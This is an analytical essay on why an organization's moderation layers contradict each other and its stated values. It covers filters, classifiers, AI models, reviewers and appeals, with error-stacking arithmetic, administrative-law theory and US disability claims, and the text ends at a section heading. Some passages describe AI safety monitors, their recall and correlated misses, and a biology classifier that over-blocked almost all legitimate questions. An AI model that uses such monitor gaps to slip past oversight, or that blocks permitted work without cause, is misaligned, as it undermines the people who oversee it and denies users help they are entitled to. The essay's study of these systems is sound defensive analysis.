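# Keeping one organization's moderation systems consistent with its stated values

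## The layers of moderation and the documents behind them

Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules for what people may post on an online service, or what they may ask an AI model and get back from it. A company with millions of users enforces its rules through several systems, or enforcement layers, at once: lists of forbidden words, trained models that score text and images, databases of known illegal pictures, human reviewers and, at an AI company, the chatbot itself, which can decline to answer.

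The layers often produce different decisions on the same content, and some of those decisions contradict the company's stated values. A platform that promises to allow human rights reporting may delete the footage, and an AI company that hopes to speed up medicine may refuse to help a medical student. AI companies now publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, but a specification governs only the layers that someone has built or trained from it.

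### One question to a chatbot

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot why some snake venoms lower blood pressure. The question has a legitimate medical answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Companies arrange their moderation layers differently, but Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic describe much the same stages.

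A keyword filter, or blocklist, may check the text first. It triggers a fixed action whenever a listed word, name or pattern appears. It processes only a string of characters, and the list is the only document it works from. If "venom" is on the list, the filter blocks the question. The professional association TSPA, in *Common Automation Models*, calls blocklists cheap, easy to scale, and best for simple, clear rules. They remain in use alongside far more capable systems. Microsoft runs them by default on the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI lists them among its own guardrails in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

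The next layer is a classifier, a trained model that scores content against a category of violation and triggers an action when the score passes a set threshold. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service whose classifiers grade each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels of severity. The service returns an error if a prompt is above the permitted level. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, so the same prompt can be blocked one day and allowed another under the same policy.

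Anthropic's biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 has its own set of written rules, which the company calls the classifier's constitution. When the classifier flags a request, the system hands it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. When Fable 5 launched, almost all biology questions were diverted this way. Anthropic then rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The venom question is hard to place even under the new rules, because Anthropic lets educational biology through but still diverts toxicology.

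If the question reaches the model, the input is much richer and includes the whole conversation, plus any instructions from the company or from the developer who built the product. The model can answer in full, answer in part, suggest something safer or refuse. Its response depends on its training, which the company bases partly on the model specification. A developer can confuse the model's refusal with a classifier's. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of technical documentation, explains that a classifier's intervention carries a special code while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, so counting refusals by the code misses all of the model's own.

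Further checks run while the model is answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, describes classifiers that track patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer until a separate check confirms or clears the suspicion. A fast classifier also scans all conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics and passes what it finds to a slower reasoning model, which sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks the high-risk types. OpenAI deliberately sets this monitor to block some help that the model's training allows, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

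The last layer moderates accounts based on their history, often in summarized form. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for misuse that no single exchange would reveal. The governing document is the usage policy, which sets out what users may do with the service, and the possible actions range from a warning to a ban. People review some cases. At Microsoft, authorized employees may assess flagged material after software has looked for patterns of abuse. Anthropic's *Platform Security* page (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but this rate is poor evidence of how many bans were mistaken, because the number of appeals was only about 3% of the number of bans.

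### One post on a social platform

TSPA gives the example of war crime footage that an armed group releases as propaganda and a human rights group later uploads. A platform might reasonably allow the human rights group's upload and forbid the armed group's, even though the footage is the same.

The upload goes to a matching bank, a store of images and videos that the company has already judged to break its rules. Software converts the file into a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for that string in the bank. Some hash functions produce a completely different string if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Others give similar files similar strings and can catch a resized copy. Neither kind uses information about who posted the file or why. The working document is the bank itself, which holds past verdicts without their reasons. These omissions hardly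 matter for images of child sexual abuse, which no context makes acceptable, but they may determine the outcome for the war footage.

Loosening the match can lead a system to remove accurate content. In *How enforcement technology works* (2022), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives the example of a misleading image about public health. One variant is a screenshot of the image with a menu bar on top. Another looks nearly identical, but two small wording changes make its headline true. A match loose enough to catch the screenshot may well catch the accurate version too.

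If nothing in the bank matches, a classifier predicts whether the footage is, for example, violent and graphic. At Meta, a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. The classifiers are trained on reviewers' earlier decisions, so they learn the guidelines as reviewers have applied them, including the mistakes.

A human reviewer takes the post from a queue. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers who judge posts one by one, sometimes with added context about a word or phrase, and who can escalate hard cases to specialists. Reviewers work from enforcement guidelines, which are more detailed than the public rules and often unpublished. A reviewer could learn that the uploader documents war crimes if someone tells them.

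A removal can also add a strike to the account. For most violations, the first strike brings a warning and later strikes bring longer restrictions on features, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. Meta counts strikes on both Facebook and Instagram but applies these restrictions only on Facebook. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, noted that Meta does not publish the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts short of disabling them, and that reviewers need a more detailed framework for permanent bans over "egregious" safety concerns. Many users appeal successfully. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the first two years of the European Union's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

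| Layer | What it works on | What it can do | What it works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | A string | Block, restrict, demote | The list |
| Matching bank | A file's fingerprint | Remove, send to review | Past verdicts |
| Classifier | A message or post, sometimes a conversation | Block, demote, reroute, send to review | Category rules, labelled examples, a threshold |
| The AI model | The conversation and its instructions | Answer, redirect, refuse | Training based partly on the specification |
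| Human reviewer | One item with some context | Keep, remove, escalate | Enforcement guidelines |
| Account enforcement | A history of use or violations | Warn, restrict, suspend, ban | Usage policy and penalty rules |

The last column does not list the company's stated values. The layers apply those values only after someone has turned them into definitions, labels, thresholds or word lists. Changing the layer can change the results even when the written rules stay the same. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a move towards newer AI systems without changing the public Community Standards. On adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people had and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

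### Four kinds of inconsistency

Two layers can reach different verdicts on the same item. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards cut its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. This was before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. The model itself had very low refusal rates when Anthropic tested it on benign prompts in the areas the company's usage policy covers. An organization can detect this kind of conflict by comparing the two verdicts, without deciding which one is correct.

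A layer can also depart from its own guidelines. TSPA cites a case in which Facebook's image recognition mistook pictures of onions for nude body parts. That error is obvious, but in most disputes an outsider would need the guidelines to tell whether the layer had erred, and even insiders can define an error in more than one way. In August 2026, Anthropic counted the very low-risk requests that its classifier stops inside a deliberate safety margin as false positives. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic used the term for uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request stopped out of caution is not a false positive.

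Sometimes a moderation layer follows its guidelines, but the guidelines depart from the organization's stated values. Anthropic calls biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet it launched a model that would answer almost no biology questions. It argues that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. This seems fair, but it also means that two of the company's values conflicted and that the rules for a classifier determined which took priority.

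Finally, a single layer can treat similar cases differently. In 2019 a Brazilian footballer accused of rape posted a video on Instagram that included semi-nude images shared without consent. The video stayed up for about a day. TSPA recounts how the case later became linked to XCheck, Meta's programme of extra review for selected accounts, and raised the question of whether celebrities were held to a different standard. Answering that requires comparing his case with what happens when an unknown user posts the same thing.

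Some differences in moderation are deliberate. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users under 18 on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods, and refuses more readily when it rates an account as higher risk. It also loosens the rules for vetted security researchers. Under its Daybreak Blue programme, the share of exploit-writing tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed rose from 2.4% to 92%. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area, so one flagged request may go to a weaker model and another may get no answer.

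Local law adds more variation. Meta may restrict a post only in the country where it is allegedly unlawful, even if the post breaks none of Meta's own rules (Meta, 2025). The company made 35 million restrictions under local law in the first half of 2025, down from over 84.6 million in the previous half-year, mainly because automated blocks in Indonesia fell, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. It is reasonable to treat a difference as intended if the company can point to a rule that provides for it and a reason for the rule. Such a rule can still produce the wrong result. OpenAI's limits for teenagers apply to anyone it *predicts* to be under 18, so they also restrict adults whose age it predicts wrongly.

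### The flagged refusal

Two layers can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. Developers can request scores from OpenAI's free text and image classifier alongside a model's answer. The sample request in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation asks the model to draft a brief refusal to someone who wants instructions for a harmful weapon, and to offer a safer alternative. The model should comply, and a safety team would want the text it produces. But OpenAI warns that a refusal "can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content".

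This is because the model and the classifier do different jobs. The model has to choose a suitable response, while the classifier has to estimate whether a text or picture contains a certain category of material. Its violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, whatever the purpose. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged. The frame does show violence, but the score does not determine whether a service should remove it.

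If a developer automatically blocks everything that is flagged, the person who asked about the weapon gets an error message instead of a refusal and a safer suggestion. If the developer also counts flags against accounts, the model's good behaviour could count against the user. Retraining the classifier to ignore refusals would be risky, because someone could disguise harmful instructions as a refusal. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, so the fix belongs in the rule connecting the two layers. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying classifier and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so a fixed threshold could treat identical text differently before and after an update.

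### What stacking does to errors

Over-blocking means stopping content that the rules allow, and under-blocking means letting through content that they forbid. Suppose a system has three layers with independent errors, and any one layer can block a request. If the layers wrongly block 1%, 2% and 3% of permitted requests, a permitted request passes all three with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941, so the system blocks 5.9% of permitted requests. If they miss 20%, 10% and 10% of forbidden requests, all three miss the same one with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, so 0.2% of forbidden requests get through.

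In a million requests of which 1,000 are forbidden, the stack blocks 998 forbidden requests and about 58,850 permitted ones. That is about 59 mistaken blocks for every correct one, even though each layer looks accurate on its own. Each added layer catches fewer forbidden requests and blocks more permitted ones. The first layer blocks 800 forbidden requests and 9,990 permitted ones. The second blocks another 180 forbidden requests and about 19,800 permitted ones, and the third another 18 and about 29,000.

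Independence is a convenient assumption and rarely a safe one. A question that confuses one layer will often confuse the next, particularly if both learned from the same labels. The range of possible results, for the same million requests, is wide:

| How the layers' errors fall | Permitted requests blocked | Forbidden requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 59,940 | 0 |
| They are independent | about 58,850 | 2 |
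| They overlap as far as possible | 29,970 | 100 |

Layers that overlap fully block half as many innocent requests as independent layers would, because they all stop the same ones. But they let through fifty times as many forbidden requests, which the second and third layers were meant to catch.

OpenAI has published figures that come close to the bad case. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the monitor's recall, the share of high-risk test items it flagged. For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on users' prompts, 79.8% on the model's answers and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts an item as caught when either check flagged it, independent misses would have given about 95% (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). The gap was smaller for biology, where overall recall was 94.8% and independent misses would have given 98.7%. The overlap in misses is not very surprising, because the test items were deliberately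 hard and the two checks belong to one monitoring system. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

The rule for combining verdicts can matter more than the accuracy of each layer. If the three independent layers above blocked a request only when at least two agreed, they would stop about 1,090 permitted requests instead of 58,850, but let through 46 of the 1,000 forbidden ones instead of 2. That tradeoff is worth making for spam. A company may well reject it for help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic's broad launch classifier reflects that sort of choice.

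### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two layers flatters them, because most content is harmless and both will pass most of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed rate of agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the rate expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, if each judge kept its own overall rate of removal but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

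A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Suppose a classifier and a reviewer each judge the same 1,000 posts.

| | Reviewer removes | Reviewer keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier removes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Classifier keeps | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 920 of the 1,000 posts, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.92. By chance, both would remove 0.10 × 0.06 of the posts and both would keep 0.90 × 0.94, which makes p<sub>e</sub> 0.852. Kappa is then 0.068 / 0.148, or about 0.46. Kappa is closer than p<sub>o</sub> to what a user would notice, because the judges agree on 40 of the 120 posts that at least one of them would remove.

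Kappa depends on how common removals are, so values from services with very different content cannot be compared directly. If both judges removed half of all posts and still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84. Kappa also measures agreement rather than correctness, so two classifiers that both mistake onions for nudity would count as agreeing. A company should want kappa to be as high as possible between reviewers who apply the same guidelines. The aim is less obvious for a model and the monitor that backs it up, because as long as both make mistakes, some of their agreement will be on forbidden requests that both let through.

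## What administrative research says about discretion and coordination

Government agencies had to keep thousands of decisions consistent long before online platforms did. A welfare office or tax authority applies one set of rules through many employees and, increasingly, software, but people with similar cases get different answers. Some researchers attribute this to discretion, the freedom to choose between outcomes under a rule. Others study coordination, including why units of one organization work against each other even when they share a goal.

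### Discretion on the front line

Kenneth Culp Davis (1969), in *Discretionary Justice*, defined discretion as the choice officials have whenever more than one option, including doing nothing, is open to them in practice. A police officer who lets a speeding driver go has used discretion, even if the traffic code doesn't mention leniency. A platform that bans a kind of post but never enforces the ban has also used discretion.

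Davis, an American legal scholar, wanted agencies to remove discretion that served no purpose and to control the rest by confining, structuring and checking it. An agency confines discretion by setting its outer limits, such as a list of permitted penalties. It structures discretion by governing how officials choose within those limits, for example by making them give reasons and follow precedents. It checks discretion by having someone else review the choice. A matching bank tightly confines the software but provides no reasons for it to use in deciding, so a user's main protection against a wrong entry is a check after the software has acted.

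*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) described the same freedom from the employee's side. It covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Their goals are often vague and partly in conflict. They are supposed to treat each person as an individual, but their classes and caseloads are too large for that. So they sort people into types, develop a routine for each type and lower their expectations until the routine seems the best anyone could do. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", although no legislature or head office chose them.

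Writing more rules may not help. The welfare regulations Lipsky studied were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so workers could reliably follow only the most basic ones. Police officers saw far more offences than they had time to make arrests for. Managers can back only a few policies with real sanctions, and they sometimes depend on workers' shortcuts. For example, brutality is against police policy, but Lipsky noted that supervisors may feel they have to overlook some of it if they want officers to risk assault.

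A content reviewer with a long queue and lengthy guidelines works under similar pressure, though the company may allow little formal discretion. Shortcuts can also spread further than in a welfare office, because a classifier trained on hurried reviewers' decisions can later apply the same shortcuts to everyone.

### From the street to the system

Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described two areas of Dutch government that had already largely done so.

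Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. In the mid-1960s the ministry installed computers, at first only to store records and print decisions. Printing from templates required fixed categories, which required standard assessments, which required standard data. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Under a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves.

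| Type of agency | Role of the computer | Human part in a single case | Who the agency depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Stores data | Full | Case managers |
| Screen-level | Assesses cases | Partial | Production managers |
| System-level | Runs the whole process | None, unless someone objects | System designers |

Traffic enforcement changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances of a speeding offence. Then the government introduced fixed administrative fines. Cameras and a central collection agency came to handle most cases. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow it.

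These changes removed much arbitrary treatment, since the software does not check whether a student owns a car. But Bovens and Zouridis argued that the discretion had moved to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who had to choose definitions and settle vague terms when they turned the law into code. For example, the student finance system used a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court did not accept. A designer's misreading affects every case until someone changes the code, rather than only the cases one official handles.

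Partial automation may be worse than full automation or none at all. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. A moderation queue in which a classifier flags posts and a reviewer confirms or clears them carries the same risk.

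The theory fits some moderation layers better than others. Agencies can easily automate an if/then rule, such as a speed limit, but a rule that only lists interests to weigh was much harder to program in 2002. A keyword filter is a pure if/then rule, while applying a model specification requires a lot of weighing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) discussed organizations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions, which is closer to how a platform uses classifiers.

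### Cases nobody foresaw

System designers cannot foresee every case. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) argues that officials and software differ most in how they handle the cases no one foresaw. An official can notice that a case is unusual, think about what the rule is for, and refine the rule before deciding. A trained classifier applies the boundary it has already learned, and its engineers can refine that boundary only after the decision, often only after someone complains.

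After mothers protested in 2008 against Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photos, the company changed its nudity policy to allow them. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exception covered photos in which the baby was not feeding, or in which an adult or an animal was at the breast. They could debate the reason for the exception before settling each question, whereas a nudity classifier would have scored these new cases without any such debate.

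The delay can cause harm. YouTube's system for withholding advertising treated videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit. Some of these videos earned money normally once their creators removed the word "transgender" from the title and changed nothing else. The same system let through cartoons of Peppa Pig being tortured at the dentist's. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubted that more training data would prevent such errors, because culture keeps changing and a dataset ten times as large may contain only one more example of a rare combination of traits. Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers only partly helps, because classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

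### Rationing exceptions

Even an official who can see that a rule gives the wrong result may not be free to depart from it every time. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, modelled a caseworker who has a limited number of exceptions to make. In each period two households arrive and one housing place is available. The default rule gives the place to the needier household. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the worker can override the rule, but only K times in T periods. The best policy is to override when the gain, Δ, is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later:

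Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of periods left, including the current one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total welfare the worker can expect by acting optimally over the remaining periods. The right-hand side is therefore the value of one extra override from the next period onwards.

In a simple example, a worker can override a rule once in two days. On each day there is a 50% chance that the rule already favours the household that would benefit more. Otherwise, the gain from an override follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points. An override saved for the second day is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average, so the worker should use it on the first day only for a gain of at least 5 points. The probability of such a gain on the first day is 0.5 × e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.30. If every gain were 100 times larger, the threshold would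 rise to 500 points, but the probability would still be about 0.30.

Pokharel and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the benefits to households come from a family of distributions that differ only by shifting or stretching, the rate at which an ideal worker makes exceptions depends on the shape of the distribution, not on how large the gains are. The worker should hold overrides back when a few cases bring enormous gains, but use them early and routinely when the gains are fairly similar, because waiting then has little value.

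Researchers compared their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there used professional judgement rather than a formula, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to recover the usual pattern of placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to an emergency shelter against the tree's prediction. A rise of one standard deviation in exits, about 4.4 households, was associated with 19% lower odds of such an override. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

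This is modest support for the model. The researchers acknowledge that staffing schedules could explain the Monday peak and that the effect of vacancies would fit any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity. Caseworkers may also have made some of the overrides because they knew something the tree did not include. Still, the model shows how one sensible person can treat identical cases differently under a single rule. A moderation team that can escalate only a few posts to specialists faces a similar choice, and may escalate a borderline post in a quiet week but pass over an identical one in a busy week. A classifier with a fixed threshold would treat both posts alike, so its decision would differ from the team's in at least one of those weeks.

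### Many agreements and one goal

In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, through public works. Almost everyone involved supported the goal, but the programme produced far fewer jobs than its planners had promised. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements, or clearances, that the programme needed. If each clearance independently had a 99% chance of success, the chance of obtaining all 70 would be about 49% (0.99<sup>70</sup>). At 95% each, it would be about 3%. People who supported the goal could still delay the programme because they had other commitments, felt less urgency or had to follow different legal procedures.

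The calculation underestimates the chance of success if officials can ask again. With one second attempt at each clearance, a 95% chance becomes 99.75%, and the chance of obtaining all 70 rises from 3% to 84%. Persistence and a manager who keeps track of refusals therefore matter a great deal.

Moderation also differs from public works in that a missed update rarely stops a moderation layer, whereas a missing clearance can stop a building project. If the people who maintain a blocklist never hear about a new policy, the filter keeps running on the old one. If a policy change requires ten updates to lists, labels, thresholds and guidelines, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, moderation continues with at least one layer that doesn't match the new policy.

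In *Intra-Agency Coordination* (2015), law professor Jennifer Nou argues that Congress and the president always leave agency heads some freedom over internal structure, and that agency heads use it to process information in light of their own preferences and the uncertainty they face. They need to do this because staff rarely pass raw data upwards. Each level passes on its conclusions instead, and the doubts are lost along the way. Two units can therefore send the agency head confident but contradictory reports based on the same ambiguous evidence. The agency head can respond by centralizing decisions, specializing or separating units, standardizing their work, setting priorities or requiring one unit to clear its decisions with another.

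In *Internal Governance of Agencies*, a reply to Nou, Carpenter (2016) objected that agency heads often reorganize for reasons other than improving the flow of information. In 1981 Anne Gorsuch, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, spread its enforcement work across several divisions, which Carpenter sees as a way to impose her policy preferences. He thinks Jane Alexander reorganized the National Endowment for the Arts during a controversy over an exhibition mainly to reassure its critics. From outside, such changes can look the same as attempts to improve the flow of information. Likewise, a platform's announcement of a new review team after a scandal is weak evidence of greater consistency. A comparison of verdicts before and after the change would be much better evidence.

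*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company whose division managers know their own local conditions and may distort what they report to headquarters. Managers who care mainly about their own division adapt well to local conditions but neglect the effects on other divisions. If the managers' incentives are similar enough, the company does better when they talk to each other and make the decisions themselves than when headquarters decides, however important coordination is. For a moderation company, this suggests that giving the classifier team and the appeals team a shared target could work better than sending every dispute to a central policy office.

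### Three standards for a good decision

Well-informed units can still contradict each other if they have different ideas of what makes a decision good. Jerry Mashaw distinguished three such ideas in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), which grew out of research on US disability claims.

| Mashaw's model | What makes a decision good | How the decision maker works | Nearest counterpart in moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
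| Bureaucratic rationality | Accuracy at a reasonable cost | Applies set criteria to recorded facts, under supervision | A classifier with a threshold |
| Professional treatment | Service to the client | Uses expert judgement in a personal relationship | A chatbot's reply to a user in distress |
| Moral judgment | Fairness between claims | Hears the parties and interprets the context | An appeal to an independent body |

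Mashaw found all three models attractive but argued that an agency cannot maximize them together. A full hearing for every claimant would be slow and expensive, and independent judges would reach different decisions. Strict criteria would make decisions quicker and more uniform but leave professionals less room to respond to unusual clients. A company that runs a classifier, a chatbot and an appeals board has probably adopted all three models without choosing between them.

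There can be conflict even within the bureaucratic model, because accuracy at a reasonable cost depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rules. Let C<sub>u</sub> be the cost of letting a forbidden item through and C<sub>o</sub> the cost of blocking a permitted one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p > C<sub>o</sub> / (C<sub>o</sub> + C<sub>u</sub>)

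If wrongly blocking a post is as bad as letting a forbidden one through, the threshold for blocking is a 0.5 probability that the post breaks the rules. If letting a forbidden post through is 99 times worse, the threshold is 0.01. Two teams with these thresholds can agree that a post has a 10% chance of breaking the rules, yet one will keep it and the other will block it. Both decisions are right given how each team weighs the errors, and better training for either team would not remove the contradiction.

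### Five causes to expect

Taken together, these theories suggest five causes of contradiction between moderation layers:

1. **Different texts.** One team may work from the public rules, another from internal guidelines and a third from a word list that someone derived from them. Bovens and Zouridis showed that this kind of translation involves policy choices.
2. **Different information.** A reviewer who knows who posted a video and why may reach a different verdict from a classifier that has only the images. If Nou is right about how doubts disappear, senior managers may not notice the reason.
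3. **Different costs of error.** A team that answers for weapons misuse will want a lower threshold than a team that answers for user complaints. Contradictions of this kind should mostly run in one direction, with the same layer always the stricter.
4. **Different speeds of updating.** A person can apply a new rule on the day it arrives, while engineers may need time to relabel data and retrain a classifier. These contradictions should cluster after a policy change or a shift in the news and then fade.
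5. **Different owners.** Teams with separate managers and targets will tend to protect their own results. Contradictions should last longest where fixing them is nobody's job.

A company can distinguish some of these causes by experiment. It can give both layers the same item with the same context and see whether their verdicts converge, which would suggest that they had disagreed because they had different information. It can compare scores as well as verdicts, because two classifiers that give an item the same probability but treat it differently must have different thresholds. It can also run old items through updated layers. Ownership is harder to test because it rarely produces a wrong verdict directly. It mostly explains why the other four causes persist after someone has noticed them.

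The list leaves out ordinary error. Two reviewers with the same guidelines and facts can still read an ambiguous post differently, and a classifier can mistake onions for nudity no matter who owns it.

### How far software resembles an official

All these theories were developed to explain people, and some of their assumptions do not hold for software. Lipsky's workers want to get through the day safely, and they can resist their managers by stalling, joining a union or doing the minimum. According to research that Alkhatib and Bernstein cite, judges have resisted software that makes bail recommendations by stalling, gaming the system and criticizing it openly. A keyword filter has no interests and no way to resist. Its workload does not tire it, so Lipsky's main mechanism does not apply to it directly. But the company's budget still limits how much checking it can do, so engineers run a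 cheap check on everything and save the expensive one for a small share of cases, which also rations attention.

A language model is between an official and a filter. It can refuse an instruction, but its developer trained it to refuse and can train it differently. It can explain a verdict in ordinary language, whereas a filter can only report that a word was on its list. But the model's explanation may not describe the process that produced the verdict. Officials also rationalize, but a tribunal can question them, check their notes and hold them responsible.

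Recent models have weakened Alkhatib and Bernstein's central claim. Their 2019 account of systems that apply a boundary fixed in training still describes filters, matching banks and conventional classifiers. But a language model given a written rule and its purpose can reason about an unfamiliar case before it answers. In the breastfeeding example, it could consider the exception's purpose. Once Facebook's moderators settled a question, they could apply the answer to the next photo. A language model usually can't, because its reasoning in one conversation does not change its training. Another conversation may end differently unless someone records the ruling and adds it to the model's instructions or training data.

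This also complicates the claim that discretion has moved to the designers. Engineers who write an algorithm settle most questions in advance, but a specification that requires a model to weigh competing interests leaves part of the choice to the model in each case. The model then has some of the freedom of a street-level official, but because it handles millions of conversations at once, the same error in judgment can appear in all of them.

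### Discretion as a remedy

Removing as much discretion as possible can make a company's decisions consistent with each other without making them serve their purpose. The Dutch grants office is a good argument for removing discretion, because its officials used theirs to reward students for not owning a car. But under a fixed traffic fine, a driver who had no chance to see the speed limit pays the same as one who ignored it, which doesn't fit any sensible purpose for the fine.

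A company that wants its decisions to match its values needs a way to depart from a rule when following it would defeat the rule's purpose. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which let people point to circumstances the system cannot take into account, along with panels of users and public access to the decision trees. Alkhatib and Bernstein suggested that whoever hears an appeal should be independent of the system that made the decision, and that users should see similar cases so they can explain why theirs is different. For example, a YouTube creator whose video discusses gender could then see that the system had grouped it with sexual videos.

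Disagreement between units can also be useful. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2018), summarizing research on conflict within government, describes how an agency that can influence but not control another's decisions creates a check by generating information. A reviewer who regularly overturns a classifier's decisions provides a similar check if someone collects the reversals and looks for a pattern. Otherwise, each successful appeal helps one user while the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

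Exceptions can create unfairness. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so granting them on request can favour men even if every official is impartial. Appeals have the same weakness, because they correct mistakes only for people who know they can appeal and think it is worth the effort. A company that relies on appeals therefore also needs to review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

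## Disability and veterans' claims in the United States

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays cash benefits to people who cannot work because of a disability. Everyone who decides a claim applies the same statutory definition of disability. Yet for decades the agency's own judges have granted most of the claims that reach them, usually after state examiners have refused them twice. Mashaw drew his three models of justice from research on this system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly studied the problem, so there is unusually good evidence on why examiners and judges disagree and what happened when the agency tried to make their decisions more consistent.

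### One definition, several decision makers

Under the law, an adult is disabled if a severe physical or mental impairment prevents "any substantial gainful activity". The impairment must be medically determinable, and it must have lasted a year or be expected to last that long or result in death. The person must be unable to do their old job or, given their age, education and experience, any other work in the national economy.

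A state agency makes the first decision. An examiner and a medical or psychological consultant usually work from a paper file, and if they refuse the claim, a second team can reconsider it. The applicant can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA employee whose independence the law protects. The judge decides the facts anew. The Appeals Council can reverse the judge or send the case back if the judge did not follow agency rules. Finally, the applicant can take the case to federal court.

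GAO's *Social Security Disability* (1997) traced what happened to a typical 100 applicants. State agencies awarded benefits to 35. Of the remaining 65, 43 gave up and 22 appealed to a judge, who awarded benefits to 14. Judges made 14 of the 49 awards, about 29%. An appeal added an average of 378 days to the wait. It is unclear how many of the 43 who gave up would have won before a judge.

In fiscal year 2003 judges allowed 61% of claims, according to GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2004). Warshawsky's *Reforming Administrative Legal Review Disability Insurance* put a later rate at about 54%, and suggested that the fall may have been a reaction to press reports about judges who ruled for the claimant in virtually every case. Both figures are averages, and the rates of individual judges can vary widely.

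Examiners and judges ask the same five questions in the same order:

1. Is the applicant doing substantial paid work?
2. Does the impairment have more than a minimal effect on basic work tasks?
3. Does it meet or equal an entry in the agency's list of disabling conditions, such as the amputation of both hands?
4. Can the applicant still do their past work?
5. Can they do any other work?

The last two questions depend on "residual functional capacity", which means what someone can still do in a regular full-time job. Once an adjudicator has settled that, a table often determines the result. In the 1990s, a person with little education and no skilled work experience who could do only sedentary work counted as disabled at 50 but not at 40. But no table covered a person who could do only some sedentary jobs, for example because of a heart condition and an injured right hand, so the adjudicator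 had to use judgment.

### Where examiners and judges part

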